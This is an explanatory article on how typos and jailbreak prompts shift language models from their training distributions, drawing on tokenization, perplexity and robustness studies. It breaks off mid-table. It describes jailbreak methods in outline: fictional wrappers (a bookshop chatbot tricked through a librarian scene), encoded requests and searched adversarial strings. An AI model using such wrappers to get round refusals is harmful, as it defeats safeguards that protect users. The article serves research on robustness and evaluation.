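# How typos and jailbreak prompts shift language models away from their training distribution and degrade reliability

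## How training determines which prompts a model finds familiar

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt from a user or program, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities from large collections of text, so how it handles a prompt depends in part on how much similar text those collections held. Prompts with typos and jailbreak prompts can both differ from that text. Typos are accidental, and human readers usually get past them easily. A jailbreak prompt is written deliberately to make a chatbot answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse.

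A typo is an unintended change to one or a few characters, which may be replaced, inserted, deleted or swapped with a neighbour. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence about the quick brown fox to illustrate common typos, including hitting a neighbouring key ("thr" for "the"), doubling a letter ("juumps"), dropping a letter ("ovr") and doubling a space. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found no agreed definition of a misspelling. Some researchers classify misspellings by how the letters changed, some by whether the writer intended them (as with "woooow"), and some by whether they came from real text or a script. The last distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because many of the typos in them come from scripts.

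To illustrate a jailbreak prompt, suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks for the ending directly. The customer then asks for a short scene in which two librarians discuss the last chapter. The underlying request is the same, but the wrapper (the framing or encoding around it) is new. If the chatbot writes the scene and one librarian names the murderer, the jailbreak has worked, though real jailbreaks seek more harmful content.

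*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) defines a robust and reliable system as one that performs consistently when a change to the input should not affect the output, and reflects the change when it should. By that definition, a model should give a misspelt question the same answer as the correctly spelt version, and should still refuse a harmful request when it is wrapped in a jailbreak prompt.

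Reliability here therefore covers correct answers and appropriate refusals. A model can fail to refuse when it should, as in the bookshop example, or refuse needlessly, as when the chatbot declines to name a novel's author. Reliability also covers calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error is the usual single-number summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration matters particularly for typos because a model whose accuracy falls on misspelt questions does less damage if its confidence falls too.

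### From letters to tokens

Most language models process text as tokens, often words or pieces of words, rather than as letters. A separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. Each token has a number that identifies a row in a table of vectors, called embeddings, and these vectors are the network's input.

The list of possible tokens comes from training too. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. This keeps frequent words whole and splits rare strings into pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "teh", which is more likely to be a single token in a tokenizer built from web pages, where the typo is common, than in one built from carefully edited prose. The choice of text therefore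 affects how a typo is split into tokens before the language model itself is trained.

To isolate what tokenizers do, the TokSuite team trained fourteen models that differ only in the tokenizer. They also list how several of the tokenizers cut "doctor" and the mistyped "doctro":

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
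| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

In one example, swapping two letters in a word makes GPT-4o's tokenizer replace its single token with two different ones. Comma's tokenizer splits even the correctly spelled word into two tokens, and the typo changes both. ByT5's tokenizer works on single bytes, so the typo only reorders two tokens. Longer words can split into more pieces. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the single token "development" becomes "de", "vel" and "oment" when a letter is missing, and "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment" when an extra "f" is added.

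When a word is split into pieces, the embeddings of the pieces need not add up to the embedding of the whole word, because each token has its own row in the embedding table. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared the embedding of "assignment" with its decomposition into "assign" and "ment" and found a cosine similarity of 0.21, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For "import", split into "im" and "port", the similarity was 0.13. The pieces in both examples are correctly spelt. The later layers of the network get no help from the table, but they combine neighbouring tokens and use the context, so a model doesn't necessarily fail on every broken word.

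### Next-token prediction and perplexity

*Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's task in standard notation. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, the model estimates $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of each candidate for the next token. Training compares this estimate with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0 when $p = 1$, 0.69 when $p = 0.5$, and 4.6 when $p = 0.01$. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the average penalty.

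The same penalty also measures how expected a finished text is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood over the text's $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens in "The doctor arrived" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05 (invented numbers), the penalties are 2.30, 3.91 and 3.00. Their average is 3.07, and the exponential of that is about 21.5. The model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens.

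If "doctor" is mistyped as "doctro", the text "The doctro arrived" has four tokens. Their probabilities might plausibly be 0.1 for "The", 0.0002 for "doct", 0.01 for "ro" and 0.02 for "arrived", which is harder to predict after a garbled word. The average penalty rises to 4.83 and the perplexity to about 126.

That jump looks dramatic because the sentence is so short. The same typo, with the same extra penalty, would raise the perplexity of a 100-token prompt from 3.07 by only about 7%, because the penalty is averaged over more tokens. Perplexity also depends on the model and its tokenizer, so figures from models that tokenize text differently are not directly comparable.

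### Three stages of training

Developers run pretraining, the stage just described, on as much text as they can collect. The TokSuite models have only about a billion parameters each, but even they trained on roughly 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The English text came from a quality-filtered selection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens.

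Text on that scale contains many misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo date the rise of carelessly typed user content to around 2010. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) gives a rough idea of the variety. It searched a sixth of the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, and found an expected 12.91 different tokenizations for a frequent word. Much of this variation isn't misspelling, since a preceding space can change the tokenization and some near matches may be different words ("projection" for "protection"), but some of it probably is. A pretrained model has therefore seen some typos in training, though any particular typo is rare compared with the correct spelling, and quality filters presumably remove some of the messiest pages.

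A pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions, as a web page would. Developers use instruction tuning to teach it to answer, training it further on example requests paired with good responses. They typically use thousands to millions of examples, which is tiny next to the pretraining corpus. People write these examples for the purpose, or other models generate them, so they are likely to be cleaner and more uniform than the web. Outsiders can mostly only guess how many typos a commercial developer's examples contain.

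Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Its examples are requests that the developers want the model to decline, usually mixed with harmless ones that it should answer, so that it doesn't learn to decline everything. Some of this training applies the ordinary next-token penalty to written refusals, and some scores responses that the model generates and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Safety training uses the narrowest material of any stage because it covers only the dangers that the developers thought of, in the phrasings that their writers and testers came up with. In practice, laboratories blend and repeat the later stages of training, so these stages differ more in the kind of data they use than in when they happen.

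Each stage of training has its own distribution, the pattern of texts from which the model learned, so a prompt can be familiar from one stage, meaning that many examples in that stage's data resemble it, and unfamiliar from another. In the case of the two librarians, dialogue and gossip about novels are common on the web, and requests for short scenes are common in instruction tuning, but the examples that taught the chatbot to keep endings secret may all have been blunt questions. A question about a "doctro" could easily be typical of a comment thread but unusual in a curated set of instructions, the opposite of a polished textbook question. A claim about distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives in use, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training stage. Low perplexity does not show that a prompt is familiar from every stage,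 because a fluent jailbreak prompt can have low perplexity and still resemble nothing in the safety data.

To test whether unfamiliar prompts cause models to fail, researchers need to measure unfamiliarity separately from failure. Gan and colleagues' search for damaging typos picked extra spaces more than any other error, and they infer from this that runs of several spaces are probably infrequent in training data. They may be right, but confirming it would require counting such runs in actual training text.

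### Character noise before chat models

The results below come from older systems that translated sentences or labelled film reviews. These systems had no instruction tuning or safety training in the modern sense, so the numbers are not estimates for current chatbots.

Researchers long paid little attention to typos. According to Sperduti and Moreo, most online text before about 2010 was fairly well edited, and research on misspellings mainly meant building spelling correctors. Interest revived with neural networks. In 2017 Belinkov and Bisk, in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems trained on clean text with misspelt French, German and Czech. They measured quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. One French system scored 42.5 on clean text. Its score fell to 10.5 when they swapped two inner letters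 in every word of four letters or more, and to 8.3 when they replaced one letter per word with an adjacent key. It scored 17.4 with human errors taken from Wikipedia edits, which covered about 40% of the words. These error rates are much higher than in normal typing, but a German speaker who had never seen the scrambled test passage translated it without trouble.

One experiment tested how the choice of training errors affects a simple French translation system that represents each word as the average of its letters. Training a copy on keyboard errors raised its score on those errors from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on natural errors only rose from 12.6 to 13.2. A copy trained on natural errors scored 27.5 on natural errors and only 5.3 on keyboard errors. Training on one kind of error made that kind familiar but helped little with the other. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness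 to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later showed that some benefit can carry over. Training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered 20% of the quality lost to natural errors in Czech and 50% in German, although it made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate test of noisy text.

By 2019, BERT, a Google model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on small labelled sets, had become the usual test subject. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) let an adversary try every permitted one-character edit to a film review until BERT's classification changed. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adding a word-recognition model that guessed the intended words before BERT read the review raised it to 75%. Models built on word pieces were more fragile than older ones built on whole words. An older word-level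 model turns nearly every misspelling into the same "unknown word" token, but each edit gives a word-piece model a different sequence, so the adversary has more chances to find one that changes the classification.

Adversarial attacks are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary typos. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), one random typo lowered BERT's accuracy on a similar review task from 92.9% to 86.1%, while one typo in the word with the most influence on the output lowered it to 69.0%. A typo in the least influential word lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

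Moradi and Samwald tested several tasks with random errors rather than adversarial ones. On sorting questions by type, most kinds of character error lowered BERT's score from 90.4 to between 76 and 79. Misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common ones lowered it the most, to 58.4. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that rarer inputs are harder, since pretraining text should contain common misspellings more often than other errors. The larger drop may be partly due to the number of errors, because the method replaces any listed word it finds and can change several in one question.

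## What distribution shift means for a single prompt

Statisticians describe a collection of examples by a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right response to it. It splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is how often each input turns up, and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely each response is to be the right one for that input. In covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), only the first factor changes between training and use:

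$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The images look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. Likewise, "What is the captial of France?" appears less often than the correctly spelt question, but the answer is still Paris.

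If the task changes instead, the same input calls for a different response. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes how to create both situations artificially for image classifiers. Experimenters can change the inputs by blurring or recolouring pictures without changing their labels, or change the task, which the paper calls concept drift, by swapping the labels on unaltered pictures. The bookshop chatbot would face concept drift if the shop decided that customers may hear the endings of novels more than a century old. The chatbot should then answer "How does *Emma* end?", but a model that followed its training exactly would still refuse, even though the prompt is familiar.

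*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in the inputs and proposes "pure covariate drift" for the case in which the right response to each input stays the same. Typos usually cause pure covariate drift. A typo that produces a non-word rarely changes the right response to a string, but one that produces another real word can. In a statistics course, nearly everyone who types "What is a causal relationship?" wants to know about cause and effect. On a dating site, a fair number of the people who type it will have swapped two letters in "casual", so the same string can need a different response.

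To know what a prompt with typos was meant to say, researchers start with a question that has a known answer, add typos with a script and keep the same answer. A reader may still be unable to work out the intended meaning from the altered text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) left all numerals unchanged when they added typos to exam questions, because a reader can't tell what a wrong digit in a mathematics problem should have been.

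Jailbreak prompts raise a similar difficulty. Calling a wrapped request a covariate shift means assuming that refusal is still the right response. Under the bookshop's blanket rule, it is. But suppose the rule only applies to customers who haven't read the book, and a customer writes that she finished it last night and wants to discuss the last page. If that is true, it changes the right response. Some jailbreak wrappers imitate legitimate framings like hers, so whoever builds a test set has to decide the right response to each prompt before measuring any shift.

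### Naming the distribution

Distribution shift is a difference between two collections of text, so a single prompt cannot show it. We can ask how improbable one prompt is under some distribution, or which of two distributions is more likely to have produced it. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that researchers confuse these questions ("OOD" means "out-of-distribution"). A low probability $p(x)$ is a reasonable sign that an input is an outlier. But researchers who call an input out-of-distribution often mean that it came from another collection, which may contain no outliers. In image recognition, models of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can give photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own pictures. One explanation is that the house-number photographs' pixel values have roughly the same mean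 as CIFAR-10's but a smaller variance, so they fall within CIFAR-10's range.

Comparing two distributions avoids some of this. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses a model fine-tuned on one domain to represent that domain, and the pretrained model it came from to represent everything else. The paper rejects a uniform distribution as the stand-in for everything else because random text is a poor model of what people write.

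For illustration, suppose a model fine-tuned on the bookshop's correspondence gives a customer's question a total penalty (negative log-likelihood) of 30, and the pretrained model gives it 42. The question is then $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times more probable under the fine-tuned model than under the pretrained one. If a typo adds 9 to both totals, the text becomes far less probable under each model, but the difference is still 12, so the mistyped question is still a typical one for the bookshop.

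Researchers have long complained that people call data out-of-distribution (OOD) without naming the distribution. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the common definition of OOD data as any data from a different distribution, and distinguish between transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) notes that researchers call a text OOD because it is rare, comes from another domain or was designed to fool a model. A detector that works for one of these types may not work for the others.

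Distribution shift is even harder to define for large language models, because they have several training distributions. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses separate symbols for the pretraining, fine-tuning and test distributions, and a chatbot's safety training would need another. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that the pretraining data may already contain parts of the test data. A fall in accuracy may then reflect how far the test data is from all the training data combined, rather than its distance from the fine-tuning set, which the experimenter meant to measure.

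The clean solution is to train a model from scratch on text whose contents are known, but this is expensive for a large model. Suresh and colleagues did it with a small one, a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4 that should contain practically no typos. Each character was its own token, so a typo couldn't change how the text was split. Typos are literally out-of-distribution for that model, which outsiders can seldom show for a commercial model.

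### Accidents, unfamiliar formats and selected inputs

People often discuss misspelt, strangely formatted and adversarial text together as robustness problems. These inputs come from different sources, which affects what a test result means.

Natural corruption comes from processes unrelated to the model, such as typing mistakes, scanning errors and speech recognition errors. The frequency of each error depends on the people and equipment that produce the text, so a useful measure of reliability averages over errors according to how often they occur in practice. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) treats image corruptions as a standard case of inputs that change while their labels stay the same.

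A prompt can have an unfamiliar format without being damaged, such as a recipe written as a sonnet or a legal question laid out as a spreadsheet row. Undamaged text can even be further from the training data than damaged text. Suresh and colleagues measured this in their toy model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a small number of components. Their "energy score" rises when the rebuilt vector is inaccurate, or when rebuilding it takes components that seldom appeared on the training text. The average score was 527.9 for ordinary stories, 558.0 for modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with typos in half of their words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

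An input is selected, by contrast, when someone finds it by trying many inputs and keeping the ones that make the model fail. Suppose each possible typo in a question has a 1% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, independently of the others. A user who makes one typo at random has a 1% chance of a wrong answer. A tester who tries 100 typos has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of finding one that causes a wrong answer, and with 1,000 tries the chance is above 99.99%. The typo the tester reports looks like any other. It doesn't show that typos usually cause wrong answers, but the 1% figure understates the risk from someone who is searching for failures.

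A prompt can have an unfamiliar format and also be selected because it works, as when an attacker encodes a request, finds that the model answers it and posts the prompt online. Jailbreak prompts in general are selected this way, because people share the ones that worked. An experiment that compares random typos with well-known jailbreak prompts therefore varies both the kind of text and how strongly the prompts were selected for success.

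### Perplexity as a measure of distance

Perplexity is an obvious candidate for measuring how far a prompt lies from the training data, since it needs only the model's own probabilities, and it works well for some shifts. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* fine-tuned GPT-2 on one collection of texts and tested whether perplexity could separate that collection from another. Scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. With GPT-2 fine-tuned on short film reviews, perplexity scored 98.7 at separating them from Yelp reviews of businesses, while the confidence of a sentiment classifier trained on the same film reviews scored only 57.5. When the task was to detect news stories on topics missing from the training set, confidence did better, scoring 78.9 against 60.2 for perplexity. Perplexity responds to style and subject matter even when they have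 no bearing on the task. The sentiment classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of the film reviews, so its accuracy did not fall on the Yelp reviews even though perplexity separated them almost perfectly from the film reviews.

Perplexity can also be low for a strange prompt. The same paper found that repetition sharply raises the probability that language models assign to a text, so a prompt that consists of one sentence repeated forty times has low perplexity.

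The most detailed evidence on damaged text comes from Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They altered 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in six ways. They replaced characters at random, characters with neighbouring keys, tokens with random tokens, words with random words, and words with synonyms, and they shuffled the tokens within one stretch of the passage. They ran the results through four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives their averages for the smallest GPT-2. Output divergence is the share of the model's continuation that would need editing to match its continuation of the clean passage.

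| Change to the text | Average penalty at 5% | at 30% | at 50% | Output divergence at 5% | at 30% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.917 | 3.917 | 3.917 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random characters | 6.096 | 7.213 | 6.732 | 0.544 | 0.883 | 0.932 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.908 | 7.194 | 6.963 | 0.514 | 0.796 | 0.852 |
| Random tokens | 4.806 | 8.569 | 10.238 | 0.179 | 0.577 | 0.669 |
| Random words | 4.674 | 7.376 | 8.561 | 0.205 | 0.569 | 0.661 |
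| Synonyms | 4.212 | 5.427 | 6.069 | 0.130 | 0.421 | 0.543 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.372 | 6.016 | 6.929 | 0.111 | 0.387 | 0.507 |

Clean text has a perplexity of $e^{3.917}$, about 50. With 5% keyboard typos, perplexity rises to $e^{5.908}$, about 368, while with 5% synonyms it rises to only about 67. Typos therefore seem to push the text much further from the training distribution than synonyms do.

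The 5% rates are not directly comparable, because they refer to characters for the two character-level changes and to tokens or words for the others. At 5% of characters, a five-letter word has a $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, chance of at least one error, so passages with character-level changes have perhaps four or five times as many altered words as the synonym passages. Typos are still more disruptive after allowing for this difference. Even with 30% of words selected for a synonym, the average penalty was 5.427, below the figure for 5% typos.

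A bigger problem is that Chan and colleagues' formula averages the penalty over all of the altered text, including the typos. Part of the rise therefore reflects how improbable the typos are, rather than how well the model can still use the rest of the passage. In the invented figures for "The doctro arrived", the typo raised the penalty by 9.2 for "doctro" and by 0.9 for "arrived". About 91% of the extra penalty thus comes from the typo itself, and only 9% from worse prediction of the intact text. The real split for GPT-2 would depend on the passage, but it would be easy to measure by scoring only the intact tokens. Suresh and colleagues do something close to this in their training experiments, where they leave the mistyped positions out of the loss.

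When the share of random characters rises from 30% to 50%, the average penalty falls from 7.213 to 6.732. It also falls for keyboard typos. By this measure, a passage with half its characters replaced is closer to normal text than one with 30% replaced, which is absurd. Output divergence rises over the same range, from 0.883 to 0.932.

Tokenization probably explains the fall. When half of the characters are replaced, 97% of five-letter words contain an error, and the tokenizer breaks most of the passage into pieces of one or two characters. There are far fewer possible pieces of that length than possible words, so once the text is plainly gibberish, a model can predict them moderately well by spreading its guesses over letters, digits and punctuation. Many of these low-penalty tokens now count toward the average. Random tokens are harder to predict because any of the 50,257 entries in GPT-2's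 vocabulary may come next. At 50%, their average penalty reached 10.238, not far from the 10.82 that a model would get by treating every entry as equally likely.

### Measures inside the model

Chan and colleagues also looked for a better measure in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. They compared the vectors for clean and altered passages using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. Similarity was lowest for character replacements and typos, and comparatively high for shuffling. But a typo often adds tokens, which shifts the position of every token after it. The fortieth token may then be "river" in the clean passage and a fragment of an earlier word in the altered one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that for typos, words and synonyms, the score mixes this misalignment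 with real changes in the vectors. Only token replacement and shuffling keep the positions matched.

Their other geometric measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many independent directions the vectors vary in locally. For each vector, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, then infer the dimension from these ratios. Heavy character damage and random tokens both make text less predictable, but the character damage lowered the estimate in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other change did.

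The study's last measurements concern GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chan and colleagues scored each head for behaviours such as attending to the previous token, continuing a repeated sequence and promoting the token it attends to ("copying"). They then ran the model on an altered passage, replaced one head's output with its output from the clean passage and measured how much of the lost predictability this restored. Heads with higher copying scores tended to restore more, with a correlation of 0.74 under random tokens and 0.60 under shuffling. The association held after controlling for layer and the size of each head's weights, though it weakened for shuffling. The researchers note that it doesn't show that copying itself causes the recovery.

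No single number summarises all this. Random tokens and random words changed the output by nearly the same amount at 30%, with divergences of 0.577 and 0.569, yet their penalties were 8.569 and 7.376. Suresh and colleagues found even less agreement between measures in their toy model. They compared their energy score with the entropy of the model's predictions and with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an internal vector lies from the average training vector relative to the normal spread. On texts with typos in 20% of words, the correlation between any two of the three measures was between -0.09 and 0.09. Energy and Mahalanobis distance still separated mistyped texts from clean ones reasonably well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.82 and 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. The figure for entropy was 0.57. With typos in 80% of words, when the damage is obvious without any measure,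 the correlations rose to between 0.37 and 0.66.

### Random changes and chosen ones

In the same study, Chan and colleagues tested selection directly. They picked token positions at random and used HotFlip, a 2018 method, to choose damaging replacements. For each position, HotFlip shortlists 50 candidates using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in a token's embedding would affect the penalty. It then tries each candidate and keeps the one that raises the penalty most, if any does. For comparison, the researchers put random tokens in exactly the positions HotFlip had changed.

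In all six models and at both replacement rates, the chosen tokens led to a higher penalty and greater output divergence than the random ones. For the smallest GPT-2 with up to 30% of tokens changed, the average penalty was 11.03 for chosen replacements and 8.52 for random ones. At 5%, it was 5.38 and 4.81. For the larger Qwen2.5 model, it was 9.80 and 8.61 at the higher rate.

Some of this is built in, since the method searches for a high penalty and then scores well on penalty. The gap in output divergence is better evidence because the search didn't aim at it, but it is smaller, at 0.64 against 0.57 for the smallest GPT-2 at 30%. When the shortlist held only one candidate per position, the average penalty was 8.91, not much above random replacement, and with 100 candidates it reached 11.65. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from trying many candidates and keeping the worst,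 as in the example of the tester with a thousand typos.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the larger Qwen2.5 model in the study has 1.5 billion parameters. All six are base models that continue text, and the study tested them only on continuing Wikipedia articles, not on answering questions or refusing requests. Averaging and tokenization work in much the same way in larger models, so the results are a good guide to how the measures behave, but they are weak evidence of how much a typo reduces a current chatbot's accuracy.

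### Five hard cases

The common misspelling "definately" is in-distribution relative to pretraining, because a web-sized sample of text would be unusual without it, but perhaps not relative to instruction tuning. Suresh and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this kind of familiarity with typos in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Typos raised its energy scores, from 771.8 to 858.9 with 80% of words mistyped, but the scores for clean and mistyped text overlapped more than in the toy model. Further training on typos improved the model little, and the researchers think its training data probably already included many of them.

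A Scots speaker who asks the bookshop "Whit time dae ye shut the morn?" has made no error. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* counts the varieties of English that different communities write as different domains, alongside genres such as letters and fiction. A spellchecker would still flag "whit" and "dae", and a perplexity threshold might well group the sentence with badly typed ones. "The morn" means tomorrow in Scots but the morning in older literary English, so a model that replies with this morning's hours has misread correctly spelt words. The shift for that phrase isn't purely covariate, because its meaning depends on who is writing.

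The scene with the two librarians poses the opposite problem. It is fluent, and if it is out-of-distribution at all, it is so only relative to safety training. Suresh and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts as familiar in content to the base model but possibly under-represented in its safety training. They could not confirm the under-representation because they were unable to compare the prompts with the safety data.

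A request encoded with a standard scheme looks like nonsense and is unfamiliar in format, but the right response is the same as for the plain version. Its tokens are hard to predict, so its perplexity is likely to be high, though the model may still be able to read it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) place such inputs outside the safety-training data but within the scope of pretraining. They call this combination mismatched generalisation, and a single perplexity figure can't show it.

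Finally, suppose that a string of meaningless characters follows a plainly worded request. The string is natural corruption if a cat walked across the keyboard, but a selected input if a program tried thousands of strings and kept the one that stopped the model from refusing. The two strings may be equally long and equally improbable under every training distribution, and differ only in whether a search produced them. Chan and colleagues' chosen tokens had a higher penalty because the search maximised it. A search for some other effect could favour strings with a low penalty, which a perplexity threshold would miss.

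## How typos change the accuracy of answers

A few typos usually reduce a language model's correct answers by a few percent. Some typos, such as a wrong digit in a mathematics problem or an error chosen to lower accuracy, have a much larger effect. The loss also depends on how researchers generate the typos and grade the answers, so results can differ widely between experiments with the same nominal typo rate.

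*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually broad test of 18 open models (models whose weights anyone can download) in 12 languages. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026.

### How the typo generator works

The researchers wrote a program, MulTypo, that imitates the mistakes people make on a physical keyboard. It multiplies a typo rate by the number of words in a text to get the number of typos, then adds them one at a time. For example, a 40-word question at a rate of 10% gets four typos.

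For each typo, it first picks a word. The chance of picking word $w_i$ is proportional to the square root of its length $|w_i|$:

$$P(w_i) = \frac{\sqrt{|w_i|}}{\sum_j \sqrt{|w_j|}}$$

A word's chance of getting a typo is proportional to the square root of its length, so longer words get more typos, but not nearly all of them. In "The doctor arrived late", "doctor" has a 28% chance and "The" has a 20% chance, although "doctor" is twice as long.

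MulTypo then picks a position in the word, but never the first letter, because typists seldom get that one wrong. The second letter has a weight of 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights in between rise in equal steps. In "doctor", the final "r" has a 27% chance of being picked and the first "o" has a 13% chance.

Finally, MulTypo replaces a letter, deletes one or swaps two, with a probability of 28.25% each, or inserts an extra letter, with a probability of 15.25%. A replacement has to come from the key immediately to the left or right, so on an English keyboard the last "o" in "doctor" can become "i" or "p" but not "x". A swap has to involve letters typed with different hands, so "doctor" can become "doctro" but not "dotcor", because the left hand types both "c" and "t". After each typo, MulTypo halves the weight of the altered word to spread the errors through the text.

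MulTypo does not add typos to numbers, whether they are written as numerals or as words. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the typos slightly less realistic. Suresh and colleagues also left numerals unchanged in their exam questions.

At least 15 people per language labeled 30 mistyped sentences as natural or unnatural, as a check on whether MulTypo's typos looked real. MulTypo produced half of the sentences. The other half came from a simpler program that makes the same four kinds of error but ignores the keyboard layout. English participants accepted 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences on average, and 4.8 of the 15 others. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where participants accepted 6.0 MulTypo sentences and 6.6 of the others.

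English participants still found a third of the MulTypo sentences unnatural. This is probably due largely to the typo rates, which were 10%, 40% and 70%. Participants found fewer sentences natural as the rate rose. People rarely make seven typos in ten words, so the results at 10% are the most relevant to ordinary use.

### Losses on different tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested models from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 families. They put typos into the questions and texts but not the instructions, and usually gave each model three worked examples first. Their averages for each task cover the instruction-tuned versions of the models.

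Typos did little harm on XNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen's average score barely changed at a typo rate of 10%, and even at 70% the OLMo models lost less than ten points. On Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, Qwen's score fell from just over 50% to about 45% at a typo rate of 10%. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, Qwen's score fell from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

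Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. This is plausible, because one misread word early in a calculation can spoil every later step. But the difference could also come from the answer formats. XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that guesses is right about a third of the time and its score can't fall much below that, whereas MGSM asks for a number, which a guess almost never gets right.

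Some of the apparent robustness of classification comes from the points a model can get by guessing, which would score 33.3% on XNLI. In a separate experiment in four languages, raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% lowered Gemma 3 4B's XNLI score from 55.8% to 43.2% and its MGSM score from 53.8% to 38.8%. The XNLI score fell by a smaller proportion than the MGSM score, which fell by 28%, but its margin over guessing shrank by 56%, from 22.5 points to 9.9. This result covers one model at an extreme typo rate, and it leaves out the step from clean text to 10%, where XNLI held up well for Qwen.

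The same team also tested three Qwen3 models on harder mathematics, using the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Each model received the problems in English, German, French, Russian and Bengali. Accuracy fell as the typo rate rose for nearly every model and language. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, lost less accuracy than the smaller ones. Heavy typos reduced accuracy most in Bengali, followed by Russian. With only 60 problems per language, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single comparison between two languages.

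Giving Gemma and Qwen three worked examples instead of none raised their scores, but the gap between scores on clean and mistyped questions stayed about the same. Using five examples didn't narrow it either.

### Differences between languages

The table shows the share of its clean score that each family lost at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over tasks. A negative figure is a gain.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
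|---|---|---|---|
| English | -2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
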